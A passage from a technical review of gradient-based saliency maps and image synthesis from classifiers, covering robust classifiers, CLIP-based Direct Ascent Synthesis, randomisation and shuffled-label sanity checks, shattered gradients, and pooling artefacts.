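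If the logits were good log-densities, this loop would climb towards a probable image of the class. For class 1 of the two-pixel images with shared noise, ascent on the true log-density stops at the class mean, (1, 0). Ascent on the logit of the best possible classifier never stops, because its gradient is (5.26, −4.74) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0), it passes through (3, −2.7), where the log-odds of class 1 are about 57. But the two pixels of real class 1 images usually brighten together, and at this point the difference between them is more than ten standard deviations from its average. So even the best possible classifier can lead the loop to an absurd image. Such an image is evidence that the logits are not good log-densities, but it is not evidence that the gradient is uninformative about the class.

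### Ordinary and robust classifiers

Following an ordinary image classifier's gradient mostly produces nonsense. In *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarially-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination*, Golan, Ganz and Elad (2024) write that the network usually becomes confident of the target class while the picture hardly looks different. The changes still carry class information, since the baseline network of Srinivas and Fleuret scored 59% on the GAN-test, where guessing would score 1%.

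Researchers have long added an *image prior*, a rule that favours picture-like solutions, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, but this doesn't always work well. *VITAL* (2025) generated class images with several methods and tested whether the same network classified them correctly. Most methods did poorly, although they had maximised the right logit. This may be partly because raising one logit can also raise the part shared by all of them, so another class's logit can still be the highest. Only VITAL and an older method, DeepInversion, reached almost 100% accuracy, and both use statistics of the network's features.

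Robust classifiers need much less help to generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a standard ResNet-50. They started each image from a blurry field of colour rather than static, drawing this seed from a Gaussian fitted to real images of the target class. They then took 60 steps to lower the cross-entropy loss for that class, keeping the image within a fixed distance of the seed.

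They measured the results with FID and with the Inception Score, which is higher when a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and assigns many different labels across the set. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are dedicated image generators.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
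| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on one measure and did much worse on the other. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too, so those networks label the images confidently even though the images don't match the statistics of real photographs. One would expect this from a process that maximises class evidence. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so generating recognisable images doesn't require high accuracy.

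The seeds account for part of the result. Each ImageNet image could move up to a distance of 40 from its seed, over 150,528 pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is at most about 0.10 per value. Much of the broad colour layout must therefore come from the seed, which is drawn from a simple density model fitted to real images. Santurkar and colleagues give no scores for the seeds alone, or for an ordinary classifier started from the same seeds.

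Their loop also gives little evidence about the implicit density of all images, because it lowers the cross-entropy loss and so follows only the class part of the gradient.

Density information seems to improve generated images beyond what robust class information achieves alone. Golan and colleagues used a robust classifier to refine images from a fast generator. They then also trained the classifier's logits to be high for real images and low for generated ones, which improved FID by 11.2% over refining with a robust classifier alone.

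### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (February 2025), Fort and Whitaker generated coherent pictures with frozen CLIP models, without adversarial training. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and gradient ascent adjusts the picture to raise the cosine similarity between the lists. The prompts included a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night.

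Their main change was to stop adjusting the pixels directly. They wrote the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

where P_r is a small picture of r by r pixels, with sizes from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. The method enlarges all the components to full size and adds them, and the tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Every step changes all the components together.

The loop ran for 100 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2. At each step, Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. They also averaged over three CLIP models, although they found that one was enough.

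Fort and Whitaker's ablation consists of three pictures. Adjusting pixels directly gives an adversarial pattern. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gives some structure but no coherent scene. Also adding the components at many sizes gives a natural-looking picture. They state that neither the altered copies nor the components are sufficient alone. They report no image-quality scores, so the size of each effect is unknown.

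As with SmoothGrad, averaging over noisy copies makes the loop follow the gradient of a smoothed version of CLIP, which is less sensitive to fine static than the original. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, a 2024 paper on the same kind of gradient ascent, calls such alterations image priors.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that plain gradient ascent produces adversarial noise with ordinary CLIP but recognisable content with robust CLIP. Optimising several altered copies of the image together lets ordinary CLIP produce meaningful pictures too, but robust CLIP still produces clearly better ones.

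Fort and Whitaker also mention that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason. They don't identify the models or give their classification accuracy. If some of them classify as well as the others, then classifying well isn't enough to make the method work.

### How much the components contribute

Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectrum of their images follows 1/f², as it does in natural images, which means that coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. They credit this to the components, and some algebra suggests that they are right. Let U_r be the matrix that enlarges P_r, and let g be the gradient with respect to the sum inside the tanh. A gradient step of size η changes P_r by ηU_rᵀg, so it changes the sum by

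η (Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ) g

The matrix in brackets is fixed and does not depend on CLIP. If the enlargement is smooth, U_rU_rᵀ amplifies the patterns that component r can represent by about (224/r)². Only components with r of at least 2k can represent a pattern with k light-dark cycles across the image. If the components include every size from 1 to 224, the total amplification falls roughly as 1/k, except for the finest patterns.

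Power is amplitude squared, so even if g were pure static, the change to the sum would have a power spectrum of roughly 1/f² and look like clouds. The tanh and the repeated steps complicate the calculation, but the spectrum still isn't evidence that CLIP has learned the statistics of natural images.

*Deep Image Prior* provides a more general control. In this 2017 paper, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky trained a convolutional network, starting from random weights and using a fixed random input, to output one target image. They used no other training images. The network matched a natural photograph quickly, even with noise added, but was much slower to match white noise or a photograph with scrambled pixels. If training on a noisy photograph stops early, the network therefore reproduces the photograph and leaves out much of the noise.

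An untrained network can supply a good deal of image structure. On a standard set of nine noisy colour images, the average of two runs reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 31.00 decibels, compared with 31.42 for CBM3D, an established denoising method that also needs no training. When enlarging small images fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.90 on one test set, while standard bicubic enlargement scored 28.43 and a trained network scored 32.10.

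This structure is generic. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) proved that as the network gets wider, its prior approaches a stationary Gaussian process. In such a process, the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, so it has no information about what birds or volcanoes look like. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) found that the network fits coarse patterns first, which makes early stopping act like a blur. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports that even a much simpler generator, with no trainable filters wider than one pixel, fits a natural image much faster than noise.

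Ulyanov and colleagues also applied their prior to an ordinary classifier. They recorded how one layer of AlexNet responded to a photograph, then searched for an image that produced the same response. With a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, the search still produced noisy images for the deeper layers. When the untrained network generated the image, the result was often interpretable. AlexNet did not change, so the improvement came entirely from how the search represented the image. Matching a layer's response is easier than generating an image from a label, though, because the response carries far more information about the photograph than the label does.

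### Class evidence or image density

Fort and Whitaker conclude that training a classifier also preserves much of the information needed to generate images, and that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". They concede they have no complete theory of why the components prevent adversarial patterns.

A more modest reading uses the earlier split of log p(x, y) into log p(y|x) and log p(x). CLIP could supply the gradient of log p(y|x), the evidence for the caption, while the components and altered copies crudely stand in for the gradient of log p(x). *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) makes this division explicitly, using a diffusion model to provide the density and a robust classifier to steer it towards a class. In Direct Ascent Synthesis, the smoothing would take the place of the diffusion model.

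Fort and Whitaker had to add corrective prompts, which supports the modest reading. They subtracted the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the caption from appearing as text in the picture. The words "volcanic eruption" in a picture are strong evidence for that caption, but few photographs of eruptions contain them. They discouraged stacked images in the same way. A good density model of photographs would have made both corrections unnecessary.

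Even on the modest reading, CLIP has learned a great deal, because no smoothing rule contains the layout of a street in Cambridge or the stars on the Brazilian flag. A detailed caption can favour a particular layout, so training a network to match captions to pictures rewards it for recognising that layout. CLIP could learn this without learning how probable the picture is.

In January 2026, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues tested how much recognisable content the method recovers when applied to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they recorded the model's internal response to a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer, then adjusted an image until the model's response to it at that layer pointed in the same direction. They then used GPT-5, which had no part in making the images, to label what each one showed.

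At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons when it was told the category; guessing among the four seasons would give 25%. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer, even when told the category. Wybitul and colleagues note that many of the images GPT-5 recognised would not be easy for people to recognise, and that some contained written words.

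Recognition fell sharply for nearly every category at layers 15 and 20. The image components were the same at every layer, so they can't produce recognisable content by themselves. Some other settings varied between layers, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. The result supports the claim that the gradient carries information about the concept, but it doesn't test whether the model represents how probable an image is.

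### Generation without a class or caption

A density model should also produce plausible images without being given a class. In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) claim to get such images from frozen networks, including a ResNet classifier and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

Their method makes two altered copies of the image, measures how much the network's features differ between them, and computes the gradient of this difference with respect to the *weights*. It then changes the image so that a training step on it would push the weights in the direction they already point, rather than changing it to increase a logit. The reasoning relies on the condition at convergence that Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used, which makes the final weights proportional to the summed training steps over the data. If the method works for this reason, it supports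 the idea that training stores the data in the weights, but provides little evidence about the logits.

The generated pictures have recognisable structure. When Lee and colleagues added a class target, a ResNet repeatedly produced analogue clocks set to 10:10, the time clocks usually show in advertisements. It also produced a wine glass beside a plate, which is easier to explain as class evidence than the time on a clock. However, the typical position of the hands could still help a classifier recognise a clock.

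Their numerical test used the generated images for *quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and needs sample images to set the numerical ranges. With DINOv2 at 4 bits, 100 generated images gave a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 0.589, compared with 0.580 for 100 real photographs and about 0.08 for static. The generated images evidently produce a realistic range of feature values in the network. But an image could do that without looking like a photograph, and Lee and colleagues report no measure of realism such as FID.

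Their loop also includes crops, noise and colour changes, and some runs add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. They don't report a run on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the structure these steps and the architecture produce without training.

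## Untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is a control for claims about gradient maps, because it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. If its maps already trace the bird in a photograph, learning isn't needed to explain why a trained network's maps do. Another control is a network trained on real photographs with shuffled labels. The photographs carry no information about these labels, so image-like structure in the maps can't come from evidence about the class.

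Both controls are more informative when the structure survives. If the structure disappears, the factors that the control left unchanged may still contribute to it. For example, an architecture might help the gradients trace objects only after training has given its filters suitable weights.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) calculates what three kinds of map show in a random network. In the plain gradient, a ReLU that outputs zero for the image passes nothing back. *Guided backpropagation* also blocks every negative value that reaches a ReLU on the way back, a rule the paper calls the backward ReLU. *DeconvNet*, an older method, applies only the backward ReLU, whether or not the unit was active for the image.

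Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by a dense layer that computes the logits. Let y_j be the image patch at position j, w_i the weights of filter i, and V_ij the weight that connects filter i at position j to the logit. All the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance c². The logit is

f(x) = Σ_i Σ_j V_ij max(0, w_i·y_j)

and patch j contributes this sum to the gradient map:

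Σ_i V_ij w_i 1[w_i·y_j > 0]

The last factor is 1 if the filter is active for the patch and 0 otherwise.

An active filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so on average the active filters look slightly like the patch:

E[w_i 1[w_i·y_j > 0]] = (c/√(2π)) y_j/‖y_j‖

In the plain gradient, V_ij is negative as often as positive, so this resemblance cancels out. Guided backpropagation replaces V_ij with max(0, V_ij), which has an average of c/√(2π). The sum over the filters is then approximately

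N (c²/2π) y_j/‖y_j‖

This is the patch scaled to a standard length. Putting all the patches back in place gives a copy of the image with its local brightness evened out, whichever class the map is for.

The plain gradient contains only the random fluctuation around zero. Reversing the sign of a filter's weights switches it between active and inactive, so active filters account for exactly half the variance in every direction. The fluctuation in each patch therefore has covariance ½Nc⁴I, where I is the identity matrix. This covariance doesn't depend on the image, so the map is random noise. In their published proof, Nie and colleagues drop a small extra term that contains information about the image, treating it as negligible. The term appears to be a mistake, since it arises from giving inactive filters a nonzero contribution.

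Guided backpropagation also needs small patches. The copy of the patch grows in proportion to N and the noise in proportion to √N, but the noise also grows with the number of values in the patch. A filter of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours covers 147 values, while a dense unit covers the entire photograph, which has 150,528 values at the size Nie and colleagues used. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while the other two methods produced only noise. In a dense network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced only noise.

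Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small area, made DeconvNet begin to redraw the cat. In the backward pass, pooling returns values only to the winning position, where the unit is usually active, and this brings back information about the image. In an untrained VGG-16, which is much deeper and also uses max-pooling, both modified methods redrew the image in fine detail, while the plain gradient still looked like noise.

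So at least in these networks, architecture alone doesn't produce a plain gradient map that traces the object. Guided backpropagation pictures are poor evidence about plain gradients, because much of the structure in the pictures comes from the backward ReLU. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, similarly treats the signal from ordinary backpropagation as a measure of sensitivity, not a reconstruction of the input. Shu's method adds a fitted correction at each step to turn the gradient into an estimate of the earlier layer's activations.

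Training changes which parts of an image guided backpropagation reproduces. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the maps. Loading the trained dense layers as well made almost no difference. The maps were also nearly the same for every class, so they mainly show which image patches get through the convolutional filters.

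Plain gradient maps differed much more between classes. Nie and colleagues measured the average distance between the maps for two random classes over 10,000 ImageNet images, and interpreted the larger distance as a sign that the plain gradient highlights pixels relevant to the class. But the distance was also much larger for the plain gradient in the untrained VGG-16, which has learned nothing about classes. Two maps of independent random noise are also far apart, so this measure can't distinguish class information from noise.

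### Edges from a single random filter

The network with one convolutional filter that Adebayo and colleagues analysed seems to contradict this, because its plain gradient marks edges even with random weights. But its last layer adds up the ReLU outputs with the same weight at every position, while the dense layer of Nie and colleagues gives each position its own random weight.

A row of eight pixels shows how edges arise in the gradient. Suppose the brightnesses are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the filter is (1, −2, 0.5). Where the brightness is uniform, the filter's response is negative and the ReLU is off. Only the unit centred on the fourth pixel is active, with a response of 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which is nonzero only near the edge. An edge shows up this way only if it switches a unit on or off. The filter (1, 2, 1) is active everywhere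 in this row, so its gradient is constant except at the ends.

Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging over positions, which also gives every position the same weight. But Nie and colleagues report that ResNet-50's maps were generally very similar to those of VGG-16, both with and without training, which may be due to depth.

### How depth scrambles the gradient

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar an untrained network's gradients are at two different inputs. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if all the units along it are active. With random weights, the contributions of two different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two gradients therefore depends on how many paths are active for both inputs.

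Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as one would expect for unrelated inputs. Each layer then halves the share of common paths, so the correlation after L layers is

1/2^L

A *skip connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so a path can bypass the layer. Bypassing paths are always shared. They contribute 1 to both the variance and the covariance, while paths through the layer contribute 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. The correlation is then

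((1 + ½)/(1 + 1))^L = (3/4)^L

After ten layers, the correlation is 0.056 with skip connections and 0.001 without them. Batch normalisation slows the decline much further, so that the correlation is roughly 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers and β scales each layer's contribution. For a network with 100 layers, the model of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.7 for β = 0.1 and 0.1 for β = 1.

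In a network with one hidden layer that takes a single number as input, the gradient changed gradually as the input changed. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, and with 50 layers and skip connections, it was somewhere in between. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the gradients for 256 images also became more like independent noise with depth, and did so much faster without skip connections.

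These correlations compare different inputs, not neighbouring pixels in one map. But a convolutional network that averages over positions applies the same function to every region of the image and adds the results, so two regions behave somewhat like two inputs. If depth makes their gradients unrelated, the outlines visible in a single layer's gradient map could be lost in noise. Balduzzi and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

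The result also supports one of the SmoothGrad paper's two explanations for speckle, that the derivative fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. This support is limited to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the fluctuations to decrease during training but do not work out the details. Nearly identical images also activate mostly the same units, so their gradients should become unrelated more slowly than these formulas suggest.

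### Randomising the weights of a trained network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights progressively from the output layer to the first, and also randomised individual layers separately. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller convolutional and dense networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

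The plain gradient map changed as the weights became random, while the guided backpropagation map did not change even when all the weights were random. For one hand X-ray, the guided map from an untrained network was nearly the same as the map from a network trained to estimate bone age. As a baseline, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four of their measures.

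This fits what Nie and colleagues found, but Adebayo and colleagues were testing something slightly different, which was whether a method's maps depend on the model. They therefore compared maps from trained and randomised networks, and two maps can differ greatly even when both contain outlines of the image. The static in the untrained VGG-16 is more direct evidence that architecture alone does not explain the structure.

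### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Some popular methods multiply the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. *Integrated gradients* does this after averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph. In the weight test, the maps from these methods still showed the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized.

The bird appears because the gradient is multiplied by the image. Black pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two independent sets of Gaussian noise. The absolute values of the two products have a correlation of 0.58, because both are zero in the same places, while the signed products are uncorrelated. In a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found that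 the image dominates the product even when the gradients are random.

This explains why the maps from the randomised networks stayed similar to the originals only when they ignored the signs. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network dropped close to zero once the last layer was random. So these methods do respond to the weights, but a person looking at the maps mostly sees the input photograph.

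### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the saliency method.

In some tasks, the correct map is known by design. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after further training.

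In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps from a randomly initialized ResNet-18, and from a pretrained one without the further training, highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation maps therefore depend on training when the task requires the network to ignore part of the picture.

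For plain gradients, this also supports the explanation based on the shape of the evidence, because the highlighted region moved with the label while the architecture and the pictures stayed the same. An implicit density of whole pictures would have to include both photographs, since changing either can make the picture more or less typical. But the result is a set of example maps without a numerical score, and the maps show where the gradient is large but don't explain why it has the detailed shape of an object.

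Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise does well on the test. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average for independent noise, so a method that outputs only noise scores almost perfectly. Noise also lowers ordinary correlations. If two maps share the same structure with variance 1 and each adds independent noise with variance 9, their correlation is only 0.1. A large change in a plain gradient map therefore doesn't prove that its structure has changed.

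Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the learned network in place until the last steps, so only complete randomisation isolates the effect of the architecture. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make the output respond to it. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers above layer 12 in a trained VGG-16 and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores back through the network instead of derivatives. The maps still marked facial features and the outline of a fish, while lake water and grass stayed dark. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, because the skip connections carried the signal around it.

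The methods were also tested by covering parts of the image with blurred patches and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test, although it did worse on the weight test. One possible reason is that the trained convolutional filters have already removed uninformative background, so a map of what passes through them is useful even if it's nearly the same for every class.

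The weight test is still used in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low rank correlation between maps made before and after randomisation as evidence that the classifier's maps show what the model uses. The objection about noise applies to any such low correlation, but less to smooth maps than to speckled ones.

### What shuffled labels should leave in the map

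Shuffling the labels separates the density explanation from the class-evidence explanation more sharply. Once the labels are random, images of every class come from the same distribution:

p(x|y) = p(x) and p(y|x) = p(y)

The first equation gives ∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x), so every class has the same score as natural images in general. If logit-gradients approximate the score, their maps can still look like images. The second equation gives ∇ log p(y|x) = 0, because no pixel contains evidence about a random label. The class-specific part of the best classifier's logit-gradient is therefore zero, and any structure must be in the part shared by all classes.

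For the two-pixel images with shared noise, if the logits add up to zero, the best classifier's logit-gradient for class 1 is (5.26, −4.74) everywhere with the true labels and (0, 0) everywhere with shuffled labels. But the score of the shuffled class at the image (2, 0) is still (−5.26, 4.74), because shuffling the labels doesn't change which images are typical.

Real networks complicate the prediction because they can memorise random labels. To memorise them, a network has to find something in each training image that distinguishes it from the others, so its gradients on those images may well have structure. The maps should therefore come from new images, where the memorised labels don't help. Memorisation can still leave traces in these maps, because gradient descent adds training images to the first layer's weights even when the labels are random.

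| Explanation | Map of an untrained network | Map of a new image after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit density model | No image structure | Image structure can remain, in the shared part |
| Shape of the evidence | No image structure | No structure, apart from effects of memorisation |
| Architecture | Outlines of the image | Outlines of the image |
| Data written into the weights | No image structure | Traces of training images |
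| Lost sensitivity off the data manifold | No image structure | Structure can remain, because telling images apart requires on-manifold sensitivity |

Structured input-gradients in a network trained on shuffled labels would count against class evidence as the only source of structure, but they wouldn't establish the density explanation. That explanation allows structure but doesn't guarantee it, because cross-entropy doesn't reward a good shared part of the logits. After SGD with enough weight decay, the class probabilities determine the whole map, so any structure after training on shuffled labels would have to come from memorisation.

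Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training sets, and compared these networks' maps of test images with those of normally trained networks. The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on the test images. Their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of the normally trained networks. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and the digit remained visible when the gradient was multiplied by the input.

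This does not measure the contrast cleanly, because Adebayo and colleagues measured how much the maps changed, not how much image structure the new maps contained. The class-evidence explanation predicts a change, but the density explanation also allows one, because the score of a particular class differs from the score of all images together. Noise could also explain part of the change, though the SmoothGrad result makes it less likely to explain all of it. Digits on a black background are also a poor test of whether a map resembles a natural image. Yona and Greenfeld examined only the weight test, so their results don't settle the matter.

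A cleaner experiment would train some networks on photographs with true labels and others on the same photographs with shuffled labels, then compare their maps of new photographs with the score from a diffusion model. The class part and the shared part would be reported separately, and the comparison would be repeated with scores from unrelated photographs to measure how much similarity arises by chance. An untrained network of the same architecture would show how much of the resemblance arises without training. Stopping some runs before the network memorises its labels would help separate the effects of memorisation from those of a model of the density.

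## Pooling, strides and the high frequencies in gradient maps

The plain gradient maps of untrained networks look like static, so architecture alone does not make the object visible. But architecture can add its own texture to the map, and much of it comes from *downsampling*, the steps in which a network shrinks its grid of values. ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid before classifying it. During backpropagation, the gradient spreads from those 49 positions to 50,176, usually unevenly.

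### How a stride prints a grid

A convolution with a *stride* of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of its output. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with an image of 16 by 16 pixels, all equal to 1, and this filter:

[[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The filter covers the image in 64 non-overlapping positions. If the output is the sum of the 64 responses, its derivative with respect to each pixel is the filter weight applied to that pixel. Three pixels in each 2 by 2 block have a derivative of 1 and the bottom-right pixel has −1, so the gradient map is a regular grid of dark dots. The derivatives don't depend on the pixel values, so a photograph of a bird would give the same grid.

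In a real network, the value backpropagated from the later layers differs at each filter position. The gradient in a block is that value times the same four weights, or a sum of such products if there are several filters. The result is a coarse map, which might show a bird, overlaid with a small pattern that repeats in every block.

Larger filters overlap, but they cover some pixels more often than others. With a 3 by 3 filter and a stride of 2, a quarter of the pixels receive gradient through four weights, half through two and a quarter through only one. If the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the derivative is four times as large at pixels with four weights as at pixels with one.

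A 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case, because it ignores three pixels in four. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such filters on some of their skip connections. The ignored positions still receive gradient by other paths. When they used gradient descent to reconstruct an image from a hidden layer of an untrained ResNet-34, the uneven gradients made the reconstruction noisy. They compared this network with a version that downsamples by smooth interpolation.

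A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, which shows how fine these patterns are. The grid of dots is a constant of 0.5 plus three waves of amplitude 0.5. One wave changes sign from each pixel to the next horizontally, one vertically and one in both directions. No wave in a pixel image can be finer, and these three contain three quarters of the map's power. A filter that removes them leaves a uniform 0.5.

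### Max-pooling

Max-pooling spreads the gradient still less evenly. Suppose a window contains 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and the gradient arriving from the next layer is 1. A small change to any value except 0.9 has no effect on the output, so the gradient for the window is (0, 1, 0, 0). Average pooling would give (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Over a 2×2 window, the max-pooling and average-pooling gradients both add up to 1, so they would look alike after a strong blur. But three quarters of the power in the max-pooling gradient is variation within the window, while the average-pooling gradient is constant there. The position of the largest value depends on the image, so max-pooling can produce irregular speckle as well as grids.

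In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured this in large networks. They took the Fourier transforms of maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged the amplitudes over all directions, and fitted a straight line to amplitude against frequency. A steep downward slope means coarse patterns dominate, while a slope near zero means the map contains a lot of fine detail.

They then followed the gradient back through ResNet-50, layer by layer. The slope moved towards zero at each downsampling step and changed little between those steps. An untrained ResNet-50 gave nearly the same curve, while a version with average pooling had much less high-frequency power. That version replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max-pooling, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more.

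The results for VGG-16 are easier to interpret because max-pooling is its only form of downsampling. High-frequency power again rose at each pooling layer, with or without training. Average pooling reduced it, as did moving the pooling window one position at a time instead of two. Pooling is therefore a source of speckle in addition to what remains of the initial weights after training, and weight decay would not remove the speckle that comes from pooling.

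### Filtering the map

Muzellec and colleagues propose a remedy, FORGrad, which removes from the gradient all frequencies above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and type of map, using 1,280 photographs, and tested the method on 1,280 others.

Their main measure, *faithfulness*, combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the probability of the class rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and measures how slowly the probability falls. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. In the table, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that downsamples with strides instead of max-pooling, and ViT is a vision transformer. RISE covers random parts of the image and uses no gradients.

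| Map | ResNet-50, before and after filtering | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18, 0.28 | −0.01, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.11, 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.11, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| RISE, no filtering | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering improved most of these maps but made integrated gradients worse on ConvNeXt. In a second version of the test, which replaced missing pixels with noise, Muzellec and colleagues reported the two parts of the score separately for ResNet-50. Filtering the plain gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but it also raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. The whole improvement came from insertion. A smooth map adds connected pieces of the photograph, which a classifier can probably recognise more easily than scattered pixels.

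Filtering changes the gradient map but not the network, which responds to each pixel as before. In the example with the 2 by 2 filter, brightening the bottom-right pixel of a block lowers the output. The filtered map is 0.5 everywhere, which wrongly suggests that brightening any pixel raises it.

Muzellec and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise. They used the gradient to predict how the output would change when the image changed slightly. A gradient with the high frequencies filtered out did almost as well as the full one, and much better than a gradient of zeros or a shuffled one. But the result depends on which image changes are tested. A frequency in the gradient affects the prediction only if the image change also contains that frequency, so when the change is smooth, the gradient's high frequencies contribute nothing,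 however strongly the network responds to fine detail.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* also gives evidence that the uneven gradients reflect a real property of the network. Herdt and colleagues replaced every strided convolution except the first with smooth interpolation between two ordinary convolutions, which they trained to reproduce the original outputs. The new ResNet-50 was almost as accurate as the original (76.05% compared with 76.15%), and its hidden-layer maps were smoother. With DeepLIFT, a method related to the gradient, insertion scores were 2.1% higher on average across the ImageNet networks, but deletion scores were 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some positions more than others.

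They also tried smoothing the gradient without changing the network, by averaging four slightly shifted copies of it at each strided convolution. For this backward rule to be correct, the forward pass must also average four shifted copies, which lowered ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3%. The smoothed backward pass therefore follows the rule for a much less accurate classifier, and this can't be seen from the map.

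### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Pooling explains why the gradient is uneven within a window, but not why windows over the background receive any gradient. A background pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if every layer has at least one active unit that depends on it. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) suggests that ordinary networks do little to switch such units off, so irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs on the forward pass and the gradient returns through the same units.

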